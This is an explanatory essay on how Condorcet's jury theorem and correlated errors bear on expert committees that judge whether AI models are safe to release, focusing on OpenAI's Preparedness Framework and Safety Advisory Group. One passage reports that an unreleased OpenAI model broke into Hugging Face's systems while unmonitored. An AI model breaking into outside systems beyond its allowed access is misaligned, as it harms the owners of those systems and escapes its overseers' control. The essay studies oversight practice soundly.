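# Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated errors among experts at one AI lab

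## How experts at an AI lab judge whether a model is safe to release

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, a result in probability theory, in 1785. It holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided the voters judge independently and each is more often right than wrong. Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, a small group of its own experts reviews the evidence on whether the model is dangerous. How strongly their agreement suggests that they are right depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

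In a launch decision, a developer decides whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The developer can err by releasing a model it should have held back (a false approval) or by holding back one that was safe to release (a false rejection). Several developers have tried to make these decisions less ad hoc by setting capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards. Experts then judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough.

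### Thresholds and the tests behind them

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets the company's safety rules for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches "Critical" when it poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

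Applying these definitions takes considerable judgement. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, one way a model can be Critical is by finding and exploiting, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real-world systems. No single test measures "meaningful help" or "many systems", so OpenAI's staff run automated tests that stand in for the real danger. For each test, they set in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the reviewers can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, laboratory studies, or work by outside evaluators.

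The testers try to see the model at its most capable, so they use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available scaffolds, which are software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Even then, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This practice makes false approvals less likely, but it also means that some models carry safeguards they do not need.

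Two competent reviewers can read the same results and disagree, because the tests are proxies, the thresholds contain words like "meaningful", and the final decision requires a holistic judgement. It is therefore reasonable to ask several people instead of one.

### Who reviews the evidence and who decides

At OpenAI, the reviewers form the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions. Staff first compile the test results into a Capabilities Report. After reading it, the group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If safeguards are needed, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the measures against each, how well those measures work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose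 additional safeguards or different release conditions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reviews and recommends, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

An appendix to the framework contains the rules that matter most for anyone thinking about votes. OpenAI sets them out as follows:

- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them.
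- The chair makes any final decisions needed for the group. The company expects this role to rotate.
- Leadership makes all final decisions on release, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying.
- The Safety and Security Committee of the board of directors can review decisions and require reports. The power to reverse a decision or order a different course belongs to the board.

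The appendix does not specify a voting rule, a quorum or the number of members. A member's opinion matters only as far as it persuades the chair, and the group's recommendation only as far as it persuades the chief executive. The group may ask for independent expert opinions but is not required to. Any employee may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information, so some employees could see a recommendation that leadership overrode.

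A chair can still ask each colleague for a view and count the answers. If eight are in favour of release and one is against, the chair has an obvious reason to side with the eight, and a chief executive who hears the count has an obvious reason to feel reassured. Under the framework, the people who receive the count decide how much weight to give it.

### A framework under revision

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The finding was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this finding with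 a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the same day that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is one executive's account after the fact, and it is thin evidence about how the Safety Advisory Group works. But the low estimate seems to have been the company's and not one person's, so a vote among colleagues would be unlikely to catch this kind of mistake.

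OpenAI said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But on 1 September, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it designated Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, based on more evidence and further evaluations since the August finding. The announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 framework (version 2, described above).

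By November the process had more steps. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review to advance from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. It also says that it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Under version 2 of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed every covered release. In the 2026 post, determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, and the board committee may oversee them. The looser wording may mean nothing, since a company post is not a rulebook, but it leaves open how often the group now sees a case.

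### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group judges evidence that other people prepare, and in August 2026 it became unclear who those people were. The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta from December 2023, made a single Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations, monitoring, risk forecasts, and regular reports to the group. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was still advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution.

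The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and had given its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denied this. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carries the same denial above its original story. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams now do the work, divided by subject.

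Given those facts, the dispute is partly about whether several subject leaders under one head of safety still amount to a team. The Next Web presents arguments for both arrangements. A central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, while specialists who work next to the engineers may understand the systems better. But those specialists now belong to the teams that ship the product, and no single team has a full view of the risks.

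The change may matter less for the reliability of a verdict on one threshold than the headlines suggested. Under the old arrangement, one team prepared the evidence on every subject, so a bad habit in that team could affect every report. Under the new one, a bad habit in the cyber group need not spread to biology. But when the Safety Advisory Group considers whether a model is Critical in cybersecurity, all its members still read evidence that comes largely from one set of colleagues, so dividing the work by subject does not give them a second opinion on cybersecurity.

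### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is not the only lab to leave the final decision to named officials. It notes in a footnote that its two kinds of report parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under that policy as of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of carrying out the policy) together decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also as of 2025, used thresholds called Critical Capability Levels and left the approval of safeguards to the company's governance bodies. Neither company's published rules called for a majority vote among the experts.

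Anthropic has also used a method closer to a vote. When judging whether a model has reached one of its thresholds for AI research, it has sometimes asked a small number of its own staff what they think the model can do, and reported the answers in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models. Like the advice of OpenAI's group, these surveys are advisory. They are appealing because people who use a model every day know things about it that benchmarks miss. But a result such as "almost none of the staff we asked believe the model could replace a junior researcher" is persuasive because of the number of people who agree. If they all use the model through the same tools and on similar work, they may all be missing the same thing.

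### Probability, independence and correlation

Anyone who treats agreement among eight of nine reviewers as strong evidence is using the reasoning behind the jury theorem, regardless of who officially decides. Whether that reasoning holds depends on three ideas.

A reviewer's competence, written *p*, is the probability that the reviewer gives the correct answer. A reviewer with *p* = 0.7 is right in about seven cases out of ten.

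Two events are independent when learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Two fair coin flips are independent, so the chance that both land heads is ½ × ½ = ¼. Reviewers are independent when learning whether one of them is right doesn't change the probability that another is. If two independent reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time, both will be wrong only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, of the time.

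Correlation describes how far events go together. Suppose that two neighbours are each late for work on one morning in ten. If their delays are independent, both are late on one morning in a hundred. If they take the same train, a breakdown delays both of them, and they are late together much more often. The train is a common cause, meaning anything that influences several outcomes at once. The error correlation between two reviewers, written ρ (rho), measures the same thing for mistakes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). If each of them is wrong with probability *q*, the chance that both are wrong is

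*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

If each neighbour is late with probability *q* = 0.1, the probability that both are late is 0.01 when ρ = 0, 0.055 when ρ = 0.5, and 0.10 when ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, each neighbour is still late 10% of the time, but both are late five and a half times as often as if they were independent. Likewise, a company that checked each reviewer's record separately would not detect that their errors were correlated.

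Suppose the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe before the nine reviewers judge it, and that each reviewer has a competence of 0.7 in either case. Eight judge it safe and one judges it unsafe. If the nine are independent, the dissent cancels one of the eight votes, and each of the remaining seven multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. The odds become (7/3)⁷, about 377 to 1, or a probability of roughly 99.7 per cent. Suppose instead that the eight all relied on one test result, so that they would all be right or all wrong together, while the dissenter worked separately. Their eight votes then count as one, the dissent cancels it, and the odds are even. Most committees will fall somewhere between these two cases, and the vote count alone is not enough to tell where.

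## Condorcet's theorem: why majorities of independent voters become more reliable

Condorcet analysed the simpler of those two cases, in which every reviewer reaches a judgement separately. His theorem assumes that a group chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The votes are independent, and every voter has the same competence *p*, which is above one half. The number of voters is odd, so ties cannot happen. Under these assumptions, majority accuracy, the probability that more than half of the votes are correct, rises with each pair of voters added and approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

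The second conclusion is more famous, but mathematicians in 1785 could already derive it from the law of large numbers. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, therefore treats the steady rise as Condorcet's new contribution, and adds that Condorcet used it to argue for letting more people take part in decisions. The steady rise is also the part that matters for a committee, since no company has unlimited reviewers.

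### The arithmetic of a majority

Take three reviewers with *p* = 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the ways to pick the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. For any odd number of voters *n*, the same calculation adds up one term for each number of correct votes *k* that makes a majority:

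*P*ₙ = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* voters are right. The formula gives these values of majority accuracy:

| Competence *p* | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.154 |
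| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.621 | 0.694 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 | >0.999 |

A majority's reliability approaches certainty quickly as voters are added if each voter is good. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, note that a majority of thirteen voters with *p* = 0.8 is right more than 99% of the time. Reliability rises slowly when voters are only slightly better than a coin flip, and nine reviewers at 0.55 are less reliable together than one reviewer at 0.65. In groups the size of a committee, making members more competent usually improves reliability more than adding members does, so three reviewers at 0.7 are more reliable than nine at 0.6.

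Competence also takes time to acquire, so adding voters can make a committee less reliable when its total working hours are fixed. Arrhenius and Markström (2024) study this case in *More, better or different?*. In their simplest model, a voter's probability of being right starts at 0.5 and rises in proportion to study time. If one reviewer with all the hours would reach 0.7, three who split them equally would reach about 0.57 each, and their majority would be right only 60% of the time. The three would match the single reviewer only if working as a group made each of them learn slightly more than twice as fast.

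The 0.90 for nine reviewers at 0.7 is the probability, before the vote, that the majority will be right. Once the votes are in, the probability depends on the margin, as in the eight-to-one example. By the same calculation, a 5–4 decision is right with probability 0.7, the same as one reviewer's opinion. A unanimous decision would have odds of (7/3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1, of being right. The 0.90 averages over narrow and lopsided results, so a chair who knows the vote was 5–4 should not quote it.

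### Why two more voters help

By the law of large numbers, the share of successes in many independent trials tends to be close to the probability of success in each one. If each voter is independently correct with probability *p* = 0.7, the share of correct votes in a large group should be near 70%. The standard deviation of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 15 percentage points for nine voters and 4.6 points for a hundred. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 50%, a drop of more than 20 points. That is 1.3 standard deviations with nine voters, which happens about one time in ten, and 4.4 with a hundred, which almost never happens.

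This argument establishes the limit that majority accuracy approaches as the group grows, but not whether accuracy might dip along the way. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems* (a 2020 handbook chapter), call the steady rise the harder part to prove. The idea behind the proof is simple, though. When two voters join a group with an odd number of voters, they can reverse the result only if the original majority was a single vote and both vote against it.

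Suppose two reviewers join a group of three, and all five have *p* = 0.7. The new reviewers correct a wrong decision if exactly one of the original three was right (probability 0.189) and both new reviewers are right (0.49), for a combined probability of about 0.093. They reverse a right decision if exactly two of the original three were right (0.441) and both new reviewers are wrong (0.09), for a combined probability of about 0.040. The difference, 0.053, is the increase in the majority's accuracy from 0.784 to 0.837. For any odd group size, the ratio of wrong decisions corrected to right decisions reversed is *p* to 1 − *p*, so corrections are more common whenever *p* is above one half.

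Grofman and colleagues give a formula for the gain in accuracy from adding two voters to a group of odd size *n*, which simplifies to C(*n*, *m*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ (2*p* − 1), where *m* = (*n* + 1)/2. At *p* = 0.7, successive pairs add 8.4, 5.3, 3.7 and 2.7 percentage points as the group grows from one to nine. Adding only one voter to an odd-sized group doesn't improve accuracy if ties are settled by a coin toss, so four voters are right 78.4% of the time, the same as three.

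### Competence below one half

If *p* is below one half, adding voters spoils a correct majority more often than it rescues a wrong one, so majority accuracy falls towards 0 as the group grows. A majority of nine reviewers with *p* = 0.3 is right less than 10% of the time. If *p* is exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

Dietrich and Spiekermann offer an argument that voters who do worse than a coin toss should be rare: anyone who discovers that their judgements are systematically wrong can become competent by reversing them. But that discovery takes feedback, and launch decisions provide little. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, the model may have been safe or the company may have been lucky. A company that holds a model back never learns whether release would have been harmless.

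Romaniega Sancho (2021) argues in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that nobody should presume competence above one half without evidence. He treats the competence of each voter in an infinite sequence as unknown and assumes it is drawn from a distribution centred on one half. Under that assumption, the probability that majority accuracy approaches 1 is zero. This is a weak argument against any particular committee, because the result concerns infinite crowds and a lab has reasons to think its security researchers do better than chance on security questions. But it rightly puts the burden of proof on a lab that relies on the number of reviewers who agree, since the lab is assuming something about their competence and should be able to justify that assumption.

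A reviewer can be competent overall and still be more likely to be wrong than right on the cases that matter most. A voter's specific competence is the probability of being correct given the circumstances of a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it can fall below one half when the true answer is so specific that it seems unlikely, because people tend to miss such answers. Its example is a panel asked whether the global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Reviewers may likewise miss that a model has crossed a threshold no earlier model has crossed. That claim need not be precise, but it may seem unlikely because reviewers have only seen models for which it was false.

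Suppose that one model in five is dangerous. Each of nine reviewers recognises a safe model 90% of the time but a dangerous one only 40% of the time, and they vote independently on each model. A single reviewer is right on 80% of all models. The majority is right on about 85%, because it almost never misjudges a safe one, but it approves about 73% of the dangerous models, compared with 60% for a single reviewer. A developer that measured its reviewers only by the share of correct verdicts would wrongly conclude that the committee had made releases safer.

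### Unequal competence

Reviewers differ in ability, but this does little harm in large groups. Arrhenius and Markström restate the theorem using average rather than equal competence. If the average stays at a fixed level above one half, majority accuracy still approaches 1 as the group grows. They also report that a mixed group does at least as well as a uniform group with the same average. For example, three reviewers with competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have a majority accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.784 for three reviewers at 0.7.

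That comparison can fail when the group is small and the average is close to one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of one infallible voter and two with competences of 0.28. The average is 0.52, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because the two weak voters are both wrong, and outvote the infallible one, in the other 52% of cases. With nine voters, an average of at least 5/9 guarantees that the majority is no less reliable than the average voter.

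The mixed group at 0.80 has another problem, which is that its best member alone would be right 90% of the time. Adding weaker members to a strong one has two effects. It brings more votes that can correct a mistake, and it lets less reliable people overrule more reliable ones. The earlier argument about two newcomers shows which effect wins. If everyone in the group has competence *p*, two newcomers with competence *x* raise majority accuracy only if

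(*x*/(1 − *x*))² > *p*/(1 − *p*).

Two colleagues who join a lone expert at 0.9 must therefore each be above 0.75 to make the majority more accurate, and two who join any odd-sized group at 0.7 must each be above about 0.604. For example, two at 0.65 raise the accuracy of a group of three at 0.7 from 0.784 to 0.810, and two at 0.60 lower it to 0.781. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an extreme case that the economist Jacob Paroush worked out in 1998. If each new voter is more likely to be right than wrong but competence falls towards one half fast enough, majority accuracy can also fall towards one half as the group grows.

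The breadth of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could make it less accurate on technical questions. The head of a non-technical function may be only slightly better than chance at judging whether a model can break into well-defended systems. If the chair counts that vote equally with a security researcher's, the group may be less accurate than its best-informed member. This calculation assumes independent votes, however, and an outsider who is less likely to share the researchers' mistakes may improve the group's accuracy more than their individual competence suggests.

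### Weighting the votes

The loss occurs because simple majority rule counts a weak vote as much as a strong one. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how people who share a goal but differ in ability should combine their judgements. One of their examples is a firm run by its heads of production, marketing and personnel, which is not far from a committee of leaders from different functions. If votes are independent, the two options are equally likely beforehand and both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate rule gives each voter the weight

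*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and chooses the option with the greater total weight.

The formula extends the odds calculation from the eight-to-one example to voters of different ability, since each vote multiplies the odds by that voter's own *p*/(1 − *p*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the option with the greater total weight is the one the votes make more probable. With natural logarithms (any base gives the same winner), a competence of 0.5 has weight 0, 0.6 has 0.41, 0.7 has 0.85 and 0.9 has 2.20.

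An expert who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five colleagues who are each right 60% of the time (combined weight 2.03), but not six (combined weight 2.43). A committee of this expert and four such colleagues is right about 79% of the time under simple majority rule. Under the optimal weights, the expert decides alone and the committee is right 90% of the time.

Weak voters can still improve a group's accuracy when an expert is present. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One strong member deciding alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, and an optimally weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the two strong members decide when they agree, and the three weaker ones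 break the tie when they don't.

The weights need not be exact. In a small group, many sets of weights produce the same winner for every possible pattern of votes. In this example, weights of 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 give the same results as the optimal ones. A chair who knew roughly which voters were strong and which were weak could get most of the benefit.

Finding out which voters are most competent is harder. Shapley and Grofman suggest using each person's record of past predictions or, where there is none, asking the experts to rate one another. Grofman and colleagues suggest scoring each person by how often they agree with the majority, which they compare to marking a true-or-false exam without the answer key. If votes are independent and voters are mostly competent, the majority is usually right, so agreeing with it is a sign of ability. But if most voters share a mistake, this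 method gives them higher scores for it and lowers the score of anyone who avoids it.

The optimal weight for a voter who is right less than half the time is negative. Romaniega Sancho points out that this amounts to reversing the vote. Grofman and colleagues give an extreme example in which two voters are each right with probability 0.8 and a third is always wrong, so if all three agree, they are wrong. No company would run a safety committee this way, partly because reversing a reviewer's vote would be insulting and partly because the company would need to be very sure that the reviewer did worse than chance. Romaniega Sancho instead proposes keeping every weight positive and giving more weight to more competent voters.

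### Does a launch decision have a correct answer?

The theorem assumes that one of the two options is correct, and critics have long doubted that premise. The economist Duncan Black brought new attention to the theorem in 1958, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he dismissed the idea that an election has a correct result by some independent standard. More generally, critics object that many collective choices depend on values or preferences, so there is no truth for the voters to find. If so, no voter has competence in the theorem's sense, and majority accuracy is meaningless.

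Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that much depends on the wording of the question. British voters asked whether they *prefer* to stay in the European Union would state a preference, while voters asked whether membership is *better for the United Kingdom* would make a judgement that could be mistaken. The 2016 referendum asked what the country *should* do, which people can read either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that jury theorems need less than critics suppose. Some fact must make an answer correct, regardless of who votes or how. A standard that people made up themselves is good enough if they fixed it before the decision.

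The question "does the model pass this capability threshold?" can have a correct answer even if the reviewers never learn it. Vague wording is a problem, though, because two reviewers who differ only over what counts as "meaningful" help are answering different questions. Neither is mistaken, and counting their votes together doesn't measure anything until the committee agrees on the meaning.

The question put to reviewers must also specify how sure they need to be. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold should answer no to both "has it crossed?" and "can we rule out that it has?" The first answer favours release and the second favours more safeguards. OpenAI's August finding about Astra was an answer to the second question. Either question can have a correct answer, but a count that mixes answers to the two is useless.

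"Is the remaining risk acceptable?" is different because it contains both a factual question and a question of value. Suppose two reviewers agree that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe harm, but only one thinks the benefits justify the risk. More tests would not settle their disagreement, and a vote among a hundred colleagues would show what they were willing to accept.

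Where there may be no correct choice, Shapley and Grofman propose treating as correct whatever an infinitely large population would choose by majority vote. For a launch decision, the difficulty is choosing the population. Employees of an AI company are a poor sample of the people who would bear the risk, so a large majority of them would be good evidence only about employees. If there are instead moral facts about acceptable risk, which reviewers can get right or wrong, the theorem would apply in principle. But a good record in cybersecurity is no reason to think that someone is more likely than not to answer such questions correctly.

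The two parts can be separated if a committee votes on whether the model has crossed the threshold and how likely the safeguards are to fail, and someone who is openly accountable decides how much risk to accept. OpenAI's framework partly does this by leaving the final decision on remaining risk to leadership. But when the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, its recommendation already includes a view about how much risk is tolerable. A chief executive who hears that eight of nine members favour release cannot tell from the count how many of them were reporting a fact about the model.

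## What correlated errors do to a majority

A company's reviewers can all make the same mistake even if they vote in secret and never discuss the case, because the same test report may influence every vote. How much shared errors harm a majority's accuracy depends on how the errors are related. Under some kinds of shared error, a large group is no more reliable than one person, while under others it still becomes almost perfectly reliable as it grows.

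### Why secret votes can be wrong together

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, describe a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. It prevents them from communicating with each other and adopts the majority view. If all the advisers read the same published figures, and the figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will give the wrong answer. The advisers may also share a mistaken theory, such as the assumption that the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) are only weakly correlated. Even weather that gives them all headaches could impair their judgment at the same time.

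The figures, the theory and the weather are common causes. A bad night's sleep is a private cause because it affects only one adviser's vote, so it creates no correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that when two things are correlated and neither affects the other, a common cause explains the correlation, which disappears once that cause is held fixed. By this principle, the votes of advisers who don't influence one another are conditionally independent. Among cases with the same figures, theories and weather, knowing that one adviser was wrong doesn't change the probability that another was.

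Agreement alone doesn't show that experts' errors are correlated, because the correct answer usually influences all of their opinions. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and two reviewers with independent errors are each right 70% of the time. They agree in 58% of cases, compared with 50% if they tossed coins, because both are responding to the truth. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Independent Opinions?* (2013), jury theorems require the voters' errors to be independent, not their opinions.

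*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) offers a way to check for correlated errors. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted "not guilty", you would expect the eleventh to do the same, because ten mistakes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Under Condorcet's independence assumption, the ten mistakes would not change what you expect of the eleventh juror. Shared evidence therefore tends to make the correlation positive, because one juror's right answer suggests that the evidence is sound and that the others are right too, while a wrong answer suggests the opposite.

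### Evidence that every reviewer reads

The size of the correlation follows from how much specific competence varies from case to case. Let *C* stand for the shared circumstances of a case and *p*_C for a reviewer's specific competence in those circumstances, which is the same for every reviewer. Once *C* is fixed, the votes are independent, so two reviewers are both right with probability *p*_C². Over all cases, they are both right with probability E[*p*_C²], where E means an average that weights each kind of case by how often it occurs. Each reviewer alone is right with probability *p* = E[*p*_C], so if they were independent they would both be right with probability *p*². The difference between the two probabilities is the covariance of the votes:

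E[*p*_C²] − *p*² = Var(*p*_C).

The covariance of two votes therefore equals the variance of specific competence. Dividing by the variance of a single vote, *p*(1 − *p*), gives the error correlation:

ρ = Var(*p*_C) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

If every case is equally hard, the variance is zero and the votes are independent. Errors become correlated when some cases are harder than others for everyone.

Suppose the evidence about a model is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the rest. Each reviewer is right with probability 0.8 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. A reviewer's overall competence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as in the earlier examples. The variance of specific competence is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.04, so ρ = 0.04/0.21, or about 0.19.

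A majority of nine is right 98.0% of the time when the evidence is sound and 9.9% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, it is right 80.4% of the time (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.099 = 0.804). Nine independent reviewers with the same competence would be right 90.1% of the time, so the shared evidence raises the error rate from about 10% to about 20%.

Adding reviewers barely improves accuracy, which peaks at about 0.807 with thirteen reviewers and then falls back towards 0.80. A very large group is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy approaches the share of cases with sound evidence. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on solving difficult problems reliably, states the general result that as a group grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that specific competence is below one half.

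Correlated errors also make a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. Nine independent reviewers with *p* = 0.7 are all wrong about once in 51,000 cases. The reviewers in the example are all wrong about once in 124 cases, almost always because the evidence was misleading. Their unanimous verdicts are right about 13 times for every time they are wrong, compared with about 2,050 times for independent reviewers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that an observer who sees only the votes cannot distinguish a unanimously wrong panel from a unanimously right one.

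Their main subject is how often a panel looks divided, meaning that each side has at least two votes. By their formula, nine independent reviewers with *p* = 0.7 are divided in about 80% of cases. With the shared evidence in the example, they are divided in only 61%, so the committee with correlated errors looks more united but is right less often. Unanimity is still not a reliable sign of correlated errors, because reviewers also agree when a case is easy.

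### When the best reading of the evidence is wrong

In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes, so the evidence can mislead jurors or jurors can misread it. Unlike Condorcet, they define a juror's competence as the probability of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. Even the ideal reading can be mistaken, for example if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene.

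Suppose the ideal reading of the test results is correct in 80% of cases, and each reviewer reaches it with probability 0.8. A reviewer is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, because someone who misreads misleading evidence gets the right answer by accident. A majority of nine reaches the ideal reading 98% of the time but is right only 79% of the time, and no number of reviewers can raise this above 80%. As Dietrich and List put it, majority voting reduces the noise in how jurors interpret the evidence, but not the noise in the evidence itself.

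This limits how sure anyone can be after a vote. Suppose that, before the review, a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that the evidence is misleading equally often in both cases. If nine reviewers with a competence of 0.68 all judged the model safe, the odds that they were right would be about 880 to 1 if their errors were independent, but 4 to 1 if they all read the same evidence. Dietrich and List conclude that even a unanimous jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how little doubt the law allows. Likewise, a developer could not become 95% sure that the model is safe by asking more people to read this evidence.

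The 4 to 1 figure is an average over strong and weak evidence. Strong test results mislead less often than ambiguous ones, so a committee that knows which kind it has can be more or less confident than the average. But any extra confidence would come from the quality of the evidence, which one careful reader could also assess.

### Why independence and competence rarely hold together

Even when experts' errors are correlated, a lab can apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances if the votes are independent once those circumstances are fixed. But each voter must also be right more than half the time in those circumstances, and nobody can take this for granted.

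Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* that defenders of the theorem often switch between two meanings of probability. They defend competence by pointing out that judges are usually right over many cases, then defend independence by pointing out that once the evidence in a particular case is fixed, nothing is left to connect the votes. Over many cases competence is plausible, but shared evidence makes the votes correlated. In a single case the votes can be independent, but the evidence may be misleading and make every judge more likely to be wrong than right, as when a defendant falsely shouts "I am guilty" in court to protect the real murderer.

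In the 80/20 example, the reviewers have a competence of 0.7 across all launches, but their errors are correlated. For any single launch, their errors are independent and their competence is either 0.8 or 0.3. The theorem needs both independent errors and a competence known to be above one half, and neither description provides both.

A lab also has no easy way to find out which kind of case it is facing. Dietrich notes that an observer can often see that the evidence strongly suggests one answer, and so can predict that nearly everyone will vote for it. But the observer then knows only that the voters' competence in the case is close to 1 or close to 0. The observer would have to know the correct answer to tell which, and then there would be no need for a vote.

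The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between the two premises, though it is a tension in realistic decisions and not a logical contradiction. A lab could in principle face only cases in which the shared evidence, however weak, points more reviewers towards the truth than away from it. But it would need some reason to believe this beyond its reviewers usually having been right.

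### Better but fallible groups

Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's competence premise with a weaker one that allows for misleading cases. They assume that specific competence "tends to exceed" one half, meaning that competence any given amount above one half is at least as common as competence the same amount below it. For example, cases in which voters are right 60% of the time must be at least as common as cases in which they are right 40% of the time.

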